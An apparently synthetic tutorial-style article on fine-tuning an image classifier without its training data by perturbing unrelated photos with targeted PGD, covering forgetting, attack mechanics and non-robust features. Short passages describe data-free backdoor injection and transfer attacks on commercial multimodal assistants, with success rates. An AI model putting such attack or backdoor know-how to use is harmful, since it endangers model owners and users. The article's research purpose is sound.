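# Targeted adversarial examples on unrelated data as a substitute for missing training data

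## Changing a model without its training data

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Suppose a wildlife charity has one that sorts photographs from automatic cameras into twenty classes of animal. The charity has the classifier's weights (the millions of numbers learned in training that determine its answers), but none of the photographs the contractor trained it on. The classifier works well, except that it labels one breed of sheepdog "wolf". The charity has three hundred photographs of that breed and wants the classifier to label them "dog" without changing its answers for any other photographs.

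Training data are often missing. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) gives the usual reasons: nobody recorded the old data, a company owns them, or they are too bulky to keep using. One substitute is to take pictures unrelated to the task, alter each one slightly until the classifier assigns it to a chosen class, and train on the altered pictures as if they were the old data. This seems unlikely to work, because a picture that the classifier labels "badger" may still show a teapot. The reason to try it is what happens to the charity's classifier without a substitute.

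### How fine-tuning loses the old behaviour

The obvious plan is fine-tuning: start from the existing weights and continue training on the new examples, usually in small steps. For each picture the network computes one raw score per class, the logits $o_1, \dots, o_K$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_i e^{o_i}},$$

so that logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then needs a measure of error, and for classifiers this is nearly always the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the small example it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The gradient is the rate at which this loss changes as each weight changes, and training moves every weight a little way against it.

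The gradient of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives that class and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. Each training picture therefore raises the logit of its own class and lowers each of the others in proportion to its current probability. In ordinary training, the wolf pictures push the wolf logit back up after other pictures have lowered it. But the charity's three hundred pictures are all labelled "dog", so every step lowers the other nineteen logits and no picture raises them again. A network could get a perfect score on these data by answering "dog" to every photograph.

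The push from sheepdog pictures also affects other classes, because all the classes share most of the network's weights. Li and Hoiem explain that the shared weights change while nothing in the training adjusts the old tasks' output layers to match. The resulting damage to the old tasks is usually called catastrophic forgetting. *Class-incremental learning* (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) surveys it in classifiers that learn their classes in batches, and separates four causes. The weights drift, and so do the network's internal activations. The network is never trained on old and new classes together, so it doesn't learn to tell them apart. It also becomes biased towards the classes it learned last, and assigns a large share of pictures from old classes to the newest ones.

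One of their results bears directly on the arithmetic above. When they computed the softmax over the new classes only, so that the loss sent no error back through the old logits, forgetting fell significantly in the runs that kept no old examples. (The charity can't use this trick. "Dog" is the only class in its new data, and a softmax over one class always gives a probability of 1, which leaves nothing to learn.)

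A model can lose accuracy on a task and still retain the information needed to do it. *Learn or Recall?* (2023) describes text classifiers whose accuracy on old tasks fell nearly to zero after training on new ones, with larger logits for the new classes than for the old. Fresh classifiers on top of the same networks still did well on the old tasks, so the fault was in how the original output layer used the information.

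Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a mechanism for something similar in language models. Their simplest model is a small network that maps subjects to answers, where the representations of all subjects share a common component of strength $\alpha$. To leading order, training on new facts moves the internal state of every old fact by

$$\dot{h}_{\text{old}} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}},$$

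where $\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the errors mostly cancel. If they all lie in one region, the errors agree, and the old facts shift together in one direction. Recall collapses, but the old facts keep their positions relative to one another. In a transformer trained on invented biographies, recall of one old set collapsed, partly came back although training never showed those facts again, and then eroded slowly for good.

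The charity's data are about as concentrated as possible, with the same answer for every example, so a shared shift of this kind seems likely there too. But these experiments concern factual recall, and extending the result to image classifiers is a guess. If the guess is right, a substitute for the old data has to prevent the shared shift but may not need to teach each old class again in detail.

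### Why the gap calls for pictures

Forgetting can also be reduced without a stand-in for the old data, by penalising changes to weights that mattered for the old task or by taking smaller steps. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) calls replay, which mixes old training data into the new, a common remedy, but notes that the original data are rarely available for modern language models. It controls forgetting through the learning rate alone. Such methods limit how much the model changes, but they contain no information about how it should respond to inputs from the old task. Masana and colleagues found that, without stored examples, methods that keep the network's responses to data steady did better than methods that keep its weights steady.

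Holding responses steady is a form of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Li and Hoiem use the network's own earlier state as the teacher. Before fine-tuning, they record the old network's probabilities on each new picture, and during fine-tuning they add a second loss that penalises differences from these recorded probabilities. Before computing this loss, they soften both sets of probabilities by raising each value to the power $1/T$ and rescaling each set to sum to 1. They use $T = 2$, which turns probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. This gives more weight to the small values, which reflect similarities between classes that the teacher has learned.

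If the outputs stayed the same on all relevant pictures, old accuracy would stay the same too. But Li and Hoiem record responses on the new task's pictures, which they concede may sample the old task poorly. This worked well in their experiments. The paper on A-LTM, a nearly identical method from the same period, found that fine-tuning did much more damage to the old task than Li and Hoiem saw, and concluded that one has to keep the old data. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks. They started from a network trained on a large dataset and added small tasks, while A-LTM went from small to large. The charity, with three hundred pictures of one breed of dog, has a worse sample than either, so it needs other pictures.

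How other do they need to be? Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, trained new students from scratch on a teacher's outputs, using many kinds of picture in place of the teacher's own training set. One teacher sorted pictures into the ten classes of CIFAR-10 (95.5% accuracy on test pictures), another into the two hundred of Tiny ImageNet (65.7%). These are the test accuracies of the students, in percent:

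| Pictures used for distillation | CIFAR-10 student | Tiny ImageNet student |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own training pictures | 96.0 | 67.1 |
| ImageNet photographs of other classes | 94.7 | 59.4 |
| Abstract computer-drawn patterns | 94.0 | 56.9 |
| Photographs of food | 93.2 | 40.1 |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.4 | 11.3 |
| Random noise | 69.2 | 5.4 |

None of these pictures had been perturbed. On an easy ten-class task, photographs of food worked almost as well as the real training data, which is surprising and leaves perturbation with little to add. Perturbation might help more in cases like the aircraft row. "Airplane" is one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the teacher presumably gave nearly all of those pictures the same answer, and the student learned little about the other nine classes. Poor substitutes also do much more harm when there are two hundred classes. Perturbation offers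 a way to represent every class, whatever pictures are available.

### The method in four steps

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Any wrong answer will do in an untargeted attack, but in a targeted attack the attacker picks the class in advance, for example to make the model label a teapot "badger". The security literature calls the model under attack the victim model, and the term is used even when the model's owner runs the attack.

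1. **Choose external images.** The external dataset can be any collection unrelated to the victim's task. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) reports a related use of such images: it computes a single targeted perturbation that works across many pictures, from proxy images that need not contain any object from the original classes.
2. **Assign target labels.** Each external image gets one of the victim's classes. The charity might divide ten thousand holiday snaps evenly, five hundred to each of its twenty animals.
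3. **Perturb.** An algorithm, most often projected gradient descent (PGD), adjusts the pixels of each image in small steps until the victim assigns it to its target class. Images that never get there can go in the bin.
4. **Train.** The perturbed images and their labels make up the surrogate set. The charity mixes them with its sheepdog photographs and fine-tunes on both.

The surrogate set helps keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, even though it trains the model on answers that it already gives. At the start, the victim assigns high probability to each target label, so $p_k - y_k$ is close to zero and the surrogate set hardly changes the weights. Once training on the sheepdogs begins to shift the predictions for every picture towards "dog", the loss on the perturbed holiday photos rises, and their gradients push the other nineteen logits back up.

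In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) give evidence that such an anchor at least does no great harm. They took a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, made adversarial examples from a random tenth of its training pictures, and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs (full passes through the data) on those examples alone, using the model's own wrong predictions as labels. The classifier lost some accuracy on test pictures but stayed noticeably accurate. Substitutes that broke the link between perturbation and label did worse. Their explanation is that the false labels don't contradict anything the model has learned. However, these were untargeted attacks on the task's own pictures, so a perturbed picture of a cat still showed a cat. The experiment doesn't show whether perturbed pictures of unrelated objects, such as teapots, would work as well.

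The word "surrogate" is confusing here because papers use it for two different things. Frank and Davis use it for a dataset that replaces the teacher's original one, which is close to the meaning of "surrogate set". A surrogate model, however, is a second network used to compute perturbations when the victim's weights are unavailable. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) calls the data for training that second network the "surrogate dataset". Those data are ordinary pictures chosen to resemble the victim's data, and they don't need to be perturbed towards a target label.

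### What the person may know

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, define white-box attacks as those made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. The charity knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, which they give as an example of a gray-box attack. They use "white-box" more loosely for adversarial examples, where it requires knowledge of only the architecture and parameters. With the weights, the charity can compute exact gradients for the perturbation in step 3 and fine-tune the victim itself.

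Someone with black-box access can only send images to the victim model and read its outputs, which may be full probabilities or just a class name. They have to estimate gradients from many queries or compute the perturbations on a surrogate model, in which case the perturbations may not transfer to the victim. They can check whether the victim assigns each image to its target class, but they cannot change the victim, so they can at most train a copy. Someone who has only the list of class names and cannot query the victim has to perturb images against another model trained on similar classes, and cannot check whether the victim would assign those images to their target classes.

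### Who wants this

Frank and Davis address compression, where companies release large networks but withhold the data, and someone downstream wants a smaller network that behaves the same way. In continual learning, where a model learns new classes over time, the old pictures may be medical scans or personal data that the law requires the holder to delete. Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, perturb pictures of the new classes until the old network places them near the average position of an old class. They keep only the pictures that reach the target and use them to measure how far that average has moved after training. They never use the perturbed pictures as labelled training data, so the result supports the perturbing step more than the step of training on perturbed pictures. *NADS* (2026) works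 on the related problem of fine-tuning with an auxiliary synthetic dataset in place of the original data. It lets a spare copy of the model forget freely and uses that copy's drift to identify the synthetic samples most at risk of being forgotten.

AMUN is a method for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training examples from a trained model, typically because someone has asked for their data to be deleted. The rest of the training set may be unavailable in this setting too.

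An attacker may also want to change a model without its training data, using only its weights, to add a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small sticker in the corner of a picture. The model must still behave normally on all other inputs, or its owner will notice. In *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, Lv, Yue and colleagues added backdoors using substitute data irrelevant to the model's main task. They report nearly 100% success for the trigger, with an "acceptable" loss of performance on other inputs.

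*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoor research's standard measures for both halves of the job. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model gets right, compared before and after the model is changed. The attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that produce the attacker's chosen output. The charity can use the same measures, with sheepdog pictures in place of triggered ones. Clean accuracy then shows whether the surrogate set preserves what the victim already does, and the success rate shows whether training on that set together with the new examples produces the intended change. The method depends on both results, which have to be judged together because an untouched model would pass the first test and a model that answers "dog" to everything would pass the second.

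Preservation is harder to check. Clean accuracy can stay level while some right answers become wrong and some wrong ones become right. A stricter measure is agreement, the share of real test pictures on which the old and new models give the same answer. Both measures need real pictures of the twenty animals. Researchers have these because they only simulate missing training data, but the charity may have to take its own.

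## How targeted PGD moves an unrelated image into a class

Training lowers a loss by changing a network's weights. To make the victim network classify a holiday photo of a teapot as "badger", the charity instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the photo's pixels to lower the network's cross-entropy loss for that label.

Write $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the perturbed one, $t$ for the target label and $L(x', t)$ for the victim's loss on that label. The problem is then

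$$\min_{x'} L(x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The pixels of $x'$ must also stay within the range that a picture can have. SecML-Torch's *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks*, a tutorial for a library of attack software, sets this beside the untargeted problem, which is to maximise the loss on the correct label. The untargeted version makes little sense for a teapot, because a classifier of animals has no correct label for it to move away from. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, give this as one reason for using only targeted attacks in their experiments, which test exactly this step: they ran PGD on pictures unrelated to the victim's training data.

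### One iteration

PGD solves the problem approximately, by repeating the update

$$x^{(i+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(i)} - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(i)}, t)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ returns the picture to the allowed range. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2.

1. **Gradient.** One backward pass through the network gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss changes with that pixel. Moving against this gradient raises the badger logit relative to the others.
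2. **Step.** The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps its direction. If brightening a pixel of value 100 would raise the loss, the pixel goes to 98, however small the effect.
3. **Projection.** After four steps in the same direction the pixel stands at 92. A fifth would take it to 90, which is over budget, so the projection puts it back at 92.
4. **Clipping.** A pixel that started at 3 can only fall to 0.

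The next iteration computes a fresh gradient at the changed picture.

### Why a faint change is enough

Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 is hard to see, but it can make a model classify a teapot as a badger because an image has so many pixels. Suppose a linear model classifies images as "badger" or "other". A 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours is a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model computes the margin $m(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which is the badger logit minus the other logit, and predicts "badger" when the margin is positive. Let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, the teapot's initial margin be −0.5, and the maximum change to each number be $\varepsilon = 8/255 \approx 0.031$.

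One signed step of size $\varepsilon$ brightens every value with a positive weight and darkens every value with a negative one. All the contributions to the margin then have the same sign, and they add up to

$$\Delta m = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1 \approx 0.0314 \times 30.72 \approx 0.96.$$

The teapot goes from −0.5 to about +0.46 and becomes a badger, although no single value contributed more than about 0.0003.

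Now give the changes the same size but random signs. Most of them cancel, and the margin shifts by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\varepsilon\|w\|_2 \approx 0.017$, about 55 times smaller than the directed shift. So a classifier can give steady answers on grainy photographs and still change its answer after an alteration that nobody would notice. (This arithmetic ignores clipping. Values close to 0 or 1 can't take the full change, so the real shift would be somewhat smaller.)

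PGD takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one because a deep network's gradient changes as the image changes. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so a single step of size $\varepsilon$ would be the best possible move.

### Two ways to measure the change

The example used the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single value. The common alternative is the $L_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For an $L_2$ budget, PGD divides the gradient by its $L_2$ norm instead of taking the sign of each entry, and the projection scales down the whole perturbation when its norm exceeds the budget.

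In the linear example, both versions move the picture in the same direction because all the weights have the same size. When the weights differ in size, so do the directions. If one pixel has a weight of 0.03 and another 0.01, an $L_\infty$ step changes both by the same amount, while an $L_2$ step changes the first three times as much. An $L_2$ budget therefore allows strong changes in a few places, while an $L_\infty$ budget spreads a weak change over the whole picture.

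How much an $L_2$ budget lets each value change depends on the size of the picture. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of 1.74. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained new classifiers on pictures perturbed in this way, using an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a subset of ImageNet. Although the second budget is six times as large, the two allow similar changes when spread evenly over a picture, about 2.3/255 per value for CIFAR-10 and about 2/255 for ImageNet at its usual size of 224 pixels square.

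### Step size and number of steps

The step size times the number of steps has to be at least $\varepsilon$, or PGD can't use its whole budget. Beyond that, the step size can vary a lot, but a common choice is a quarter of the budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) both use it.

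With a fixed step size, PGD can get stuck in a loop. This can happen when the nearest picture that would fool the model lies just outside the budget. A step carries the current picture past the best allowed point, the next gradient points back, and PGD alternates between the same two pictures. It can never leave this loop, because without any randomness the same picture always produces the same next step. Doldo and colleagues often found such cycles, some of them longer than two steps, on pictures that PGD failed to push into a wrong class. Stopping at the first repeat cut the total number of iterations by about 90% on four of five ImageNet models and changed none of the results. Their attacks were untargeted, but the argument doesn't depend on which label the loss uses. Someone making a surrogate set can therefore discard an image when a picture repeats, or start again from a slightly randomised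 copy.

Successful attacks usually take few steps. With a budget of 4/255, Doldo and colleagues' untargeted attacks needed a median of three steps to make an ordinary ResNet-50 (a standard image network) trained on ImageNet give a wrong answer. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, which also used untargeted attacks, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step. Reaching one particular class is harder than reaching any wrong class. Sehwag and colleagues report that their targeted attacks usually converged within 100 steps, and they ran the rest until the loss stopped falling.

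A hundred steps per image is practical. For the charity's ten thousand holiday photos, that takes a million forward and backward passes, fewer than one epoch of training on ImageNet.

Many more steps can be worthwhile when the gradients come from a different model. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports using perturbations computed on other models to attack commercial systems that accept both pictures and text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. At a fixed budget of 16/255, average success was 29.0% after 50 steps, 48.7% after 100, 60.0% after 300 and 62.3% after 500. The budget mattered even more, with success after 300 steps rising from 4.0% at 4/255 to 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. These rates are a poor guide to the charity's results, because it has the victim's own gradients and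 can expect to do far better on a much smaller budget.

### How small and how large the budget can be

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran 100 steps of targeted PGD on CIFAR-10 test pictures against an ordinary ResNet-50 that was 94.1% accurate on unperturbed pictures. They also trained four copies of the network from different random starting weights and measured how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output on each picture. They scaled this change so that 1 equals the difference in output between two genuine pictures, one from the original class and one from the target class. A score near 0 means that the perturbation fooled the attacked network but barely affected the copies, so it probably exploited a quirk of one set of weights. They call such samples "adversarial bugs".

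| Budget (L∞) | Victim's accuracy under attack | Successful samples scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The middle column counts any wrong answer, even when it isn't the target, but it still shows that attacks succeed at budgets well below those needed for good samples. At 3/255 the victim is wrong on nearly everything, but two in five of the successful samples depend largely on quirks. The charity wants its badgers to contain whatever the victim learned about badgers in general, so it should use a larger budget than the smallest one that works. Crawford and colleagues also estimated the smallest perturbation that fools a model by changing patterns its copies share. For ordinary training, it averaged 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 3.3/255. For a network trained adversarially, meaning on PGD examples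 with their correct labels, the average was about 13/255.

The reason for an upper limit on the budget is less obvious. An attacker who wants to fool people as well as machines has to keep the change invisible, but a surrogate sample doesn't need to pass for an ordinary photograph. Sehwag and colleagues faced the same question, since their starting pictures were already unrelated to the classifier's training data, and gave two reasons for keeping a limit, neither of which applies to the charity. An attacker may need to preserve the picture's content, for example so that an innocent image still looks innocent to a human viewer. A fixed limit also makes it possible to measure how close the successful perturbations lie to unrelated pictures.

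The linear model suggests a reason to keep the budget small. In that model, the perturbation for "badger" is the same for every starting picture. It raises pixel values where the weight is positive and lowers them where it is negative. If the budget covered the full range of pixel values, PGD would drive every value to 0 or 1 and turn every picture into the same one. Deep networks are less extreme because their gradients depend on the picture. But a larger budget still leaves less of the original image, and much of the external dataset's value comes from its variety. A budget around 8/255 seems a sensible first try for small pictures and an ordinary victim model, with a larger budget for a more robust one.

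### Which pictures to start from

The starting image hardly affects whether a targeted attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier succeeds. Sehwag and colleagues found that the attack's success rate rose quickly to about 100% as the perturbation budget increased towards 8/255, both for unrelated images and for CIFAR-10's own. This is the best direct evidence that the perturbing step works.

The same test gave different results on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The table shows the percentage of pictures that reached their target class at a budget of 8/255. The target was either a random class or the class the victim initially considered least probable.

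| Starting pictures | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 itself | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| VOC12 photographs | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| Random noise | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Unrelated photographs were about twice as easy to move into a target class as images like those the victim model was trained on. A plausible reason is that adversarial training makes the model robust only near its training images. Handwritten digits were an exception. Sehwag and colleagues can only guess why, but they suspect the particular structure of those images.

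The charity can discard the failed pictures, but failures on this scale would still leave some classes short. Of 500 pictures aimed at a class, about 225 would remain at a success rate of 44.9%, and about 25 at 4.9%. The surrogate set would have few examples of the classes that are hard to reach, which may well be the ones that most need protecting. The charity would have to count the successful pictures in each class and make up any shortfall with more pictures, more steps or a larger perturbation budget.

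Random noise is probably a poor starting point for making training data, even though it was the easiest to push into a class in that table. Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures that they had adjusted to match the internal features of CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on real test pictures was 87.7% when the adjusted pictures started as other photographs, but only 45.6% when they started as noise, possibly because the pictures made from noise were too unlike real ones.

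### How far into the class

Stopping PGD as soon as the victim's answer changes to "badger" saves time, but it leaves the picture barely over the boundary, which makes it a poor training example. In the linear model, the teapot's final margin of +0.46 corresponds to a badger probability of only 0.61. If the charity then trains on the label "badger", the gradient on that logit is 0.61 − 1 = −0.39, so the sample starts changing the weights before there is any forgetting to correct. Reaching a probability of 0.95 in the linear model would require a margin of 2.94 and a budget of about 29/255.

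Deep networks are much easier to push this far. When Sehwag and colleagues perturbed unrelated images against an ordinary classifier, it gave the target class an average probability of 1.00, after rounding. Before perturbation, its top prediction on such images had an average probability of 0.53.

Besides cross-entropy they used a loss with an explicit setting for depth:

$$L(x', t) = \max\!\left(\max_{i \ne t} o_i - o_t,\; -\kappa\right).$$

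The inner maximum is the highest logit among the other classes. With $\kappa = 0$ the loss stops falling as soon as the target draws level with it, so the picture ends at the boundary. With $\kappa = 5$ the loss keeps falling until the target leads every other class by 5, which in a model with twenty classes guarantees a probability of at least 0.88. On adversarially trained victims this loss reached the target slightly less often than cross-entropy in most of their tests, so the simpler option is to use cross-entropy and keep only samples above a chosen probability. (Samples close to the boundary do have a use of their own, in the paired examples of Frank and Davis.)

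### Aiming at a prototype

Cross-entropy has no natural stopping point. It keeps falling as the badger logit rises, and enough steps on a large budget might give the teapot a higher badger score than any real badger has. The feature-space variant of the attack aims at a definite place. Just before its output layer, the network represents a picture as a feature vector $f(x)$, a list of activations from which that layer computes the logits. The mean of these vectors over a class's real pictures is the class's prototype, $P_t$. The attack then minimises

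$$L(x') = \|f(x') - P_t\|_2^2,$$

which is smallest when the perturbed picture's features coincide with the prototype.

Goswami and colleagues, who use this loss in continual learning, start with the available pictures whose features are closest to the target prototype. Each step has a fixed $L_2$ length. They set no perturbation budget and only clip the pixels to their existing range. The changes are much larger than in ordinary attacks, and a few iterations are enough. They count a picture as a success if its features end up nearer to the target prototype than to any other.

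Computing a prototype takes real pictures of the class, so the charity could use this version only if the contractor had saved twenty mean vectors along with the weights. The perturbed images would probably also be less varied than real badger pictures, which are scattered around their mean, because an attack that succeeds perfectly puts every image on the same point.

### Perturbations that don't survive handling

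A perturbed picture can lose its target classification before training begins, for example when it is resized. If the charity perturbs a photo 4,000 pixels wide and then shrinks it to the victim's input size, the shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and cancels the changes wherever PGD pushed those pixels in opposite directions. Shrinking the photo before perturbing it avoids this.

Augmentation is harder to avoid, because many training programs alter every picture slightly at random, by flipping, cropping, rotating or recolouring it, so that the network doesn't depend on such details. Crawford and colleagues tested how this affects targeted samples made with a budget of 16/255, and found that 95.1% of ordinary samples kept their target label. They also tested samples designed to fool one network but not its copies. Only 3.9% of those kept the target label, and 85.7% went back to the class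 of the original picture. Augmentation may therefore be a problem at very small budgets, which produce many samples that fool only one network, though presumably less extreme ones than those built for this test.

One can also account for later handling of the image when computing the perturbation. For a test on traffic signs, Sehwag and colleagues applied random changes of lighting, angle and size during this step, then printed the results and photographed them. Their custom signs produced the intended class 95.2% of the time. They did not limit the size of the perturbation, and the charity is also largely free of such a limit.

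The attack software needs checking too. The SecML-Torch tutorial runs the same targeted attack through three implementations on five CIFAR-10 pictures, with the same budget, step size and ten steps. With two of them, the model classified all five pictures as "dog"; with the third, only one. Five pictures are too few to rank the programs, and the tutorial doesn't explain the gap. But a charity that had used the third and trusted the target labels would have put mostly mislabelled pictures into its surrogate set. The charity should run the victim model on the finished files, after applying the same resizing and augmentation that training will use, and keep only those the model still classifies as the intended animal.

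## Why images that look mislabelled still carry the task

Once the charity has discarded the images on which the attack failed, the victim model assigns every remaining image its target label, though a person would consider almost all of those labels wrong. The pictures labelled "badger" show teapots, beaches and birthday cakes. Training on them can preserve the victim's ability to recognise badgers only if PGD's faint changes contain features that real badgers also have. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training new networks on perturbed pictures with their target labels, then checking how well those networks classified real pictures.

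### Learning from the wrong labels

The experiment has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on real pictures with correct labels.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training picture.
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD on the picture towards $t$, within a small budget.
4. Replace the picture's label with $t$.
5. Train a new network from random weights on the relabelled pictures, and test it on real, unperturbed pictures with correct labels.

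The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with many of its classes merged into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". The targets were either random or fixed. Random targets are drawn separately for each picture, so CIFAR-10's cats are spread over all ten labels. About a tenth of them are labelled "cat" by chance, but this doesn't help because just as many dogs and ships get that label. Fixed targets give each class the label of the next one on the list, so every cat becomes a "deer". The table gives accuracy on real test pictures, in percent.

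| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed pictures, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. A network that learned to match what each picture shows to its fixed label would score close to zero, because it would classify every cat as a deer. Yet the network in the bottom row, which was never trained on a cat labelled "cat", classified 43.7% of real pictures correctly. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because dogs probably make up more than half of the test, since 118 of the subset's 203 original classes are dog breeds.

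The CIFAR-10 result has held up. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test pictures, the network trained with random targets scored 55% and the one trained with fixed targets scored 44%. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Their fixed-target score is ten points below the original but still far above chance.

An accuracy of 63% would be poor for a wildlife classifier. But the charity starts with a victim that already works and needs the surrogate set only to keep it working, which ought to be easier than training a network from random weights. In another respect the experiment was easier than the charity's case, because all the pictures came from the task's own training set. The equivalent for the charity would be pictures of badgers labelled "otter", and it has no pictures of badgers.

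The researchers also had no good way to decide when to stop training. Normally one holds out some of the training data and stops when accuracy on it levels off. Here the held-out images would be perturbed and relabelled too, so accuracy on them wouldn't predict accuracy on real pictures. The charity has the same problem with its surrogate set.

### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues explain the result with a definition. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

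$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on real data, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class. Suppose a score for some fine texture of the fur averages +0.5 on badgers and −0.5 on other animals, which gives it a usefulness of 0.5. If the allowed perturbations can shift the score by 2, the worst one lowers its usefulness to −1.5, so the feature is non-robust. A score for facial stripes might have the same averages but shift by at most 0.1. Its usefulness would fall only to 0.4, so it is robust.

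On unperturbed pictures the two scores predict "badger" equally well, and ordinary training doesn't favor either one, so a network will probably use both. PGD then changes the texture of a teapot because that is the easiest way to raise its badger logit. A new network trained on this teapot with the label "badger" learns to associate the texture with badgers, and real badgers have that texture too.

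In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) contrast this with the possibility that adversarial examples exploit only flaws in a particular model, such as features it learned by overfitting. In that case, a network trained on them would learn to rely on the same useless features and fail on real pictures. The results in the table rule this out as a full explanation, but the researchers don't claim that flaws play no part.

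### Why fixed targets do worse

Under the fixed rule, a network can predict the label "deer" for a training picture of a cat from the visible cat or from the faint deer pattern that PGD added. These cues conflict on a real picture of a cat, because the network has learned to link the visible cat to "deer" and faint cat patterns to "cat". To compare their influence, Ilyas and colleagues also scored the network against shifted labels, which count "deer" as the right answer for a cat. The network matched the true labels on 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted labels on 16.2%, so the faint patterns had more influence, but the conflict lowered accuracy.

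Random targets remove the conflict, because the visible content no longer predicts the label. The same should hold for the charity's holiday photos if it assigns their labels at random. If it instead labelled every teapot photo "badger" and every beach photo "otter", a network could learn the labels from the teapots and beaches alone. Unlike labelling cats "deer", this wouldn't cause wrong answers, because wildlife photographs rarely contain teapots, but the network would be less likely to learn the faint patterns.

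Random targets make the result harder to interpret because, as Goh (2019) pointed out in *Robust Feature Leakage*, the new network might be learning from faint traces of robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Perturbations can shift this feature by only 0.1, which is too little to reverse its sign, so it is robust. Randomly assigned labels are initially uncorrelated with it. If PGD then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each picture's label, the average of label times feature becomes 0.1, which a network can learn from.

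To measure this leakage, Goh took ten robust features from a linear model and trained a linear classifier on only those features. It scored 23.5% on real CIFAR-10 pictures after training on the random-target set, and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. So some of the 63.3% accuracy in the original experiment may come from robust features. Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound because more complex features might leak more. (He compares it with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result.)

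The fixed-target result is therefore the better evidence that a model can learn from non-robust features alone. The distinction hardly matters to the charity, which can use any information about badgers in the surrogate set, whether or not a small perturbation could reverse it.

### When the victim is adversarially trained

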